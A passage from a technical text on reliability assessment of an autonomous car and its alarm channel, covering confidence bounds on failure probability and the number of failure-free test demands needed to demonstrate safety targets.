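The table treats the rates as exact, but in practice the analyst compares the acceptable value with limits that include sampling error. A point estimate is good enough for ranking designs, or for a decision that would be the same anywhere in its confidence interval, provided it comes from joint counts with the deployed controller. An estimate based on assumed independence should not be used to decide whether a system is acceptable.

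Before starting more tests, the analyst can check whether they are feasible. To show that the car's failure probability is below 30 in a million, engineers have to bring the upper bound on the alarm's failure probability down to about 0.002, which takes 1,500 demands without an alarm failure. To show that it is below 11 in a million, they need 30,000 such demands, or three million scenarios with this controller. That would lower the alarm's bound to 10⁻⁴ per demand, about the lowest failure probability that Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible to demonstrate by random testing. To meet a stricter requirement, the designer has to add a channel simple enough to be perfect, make unsafe actions rarer, or give up the claim.
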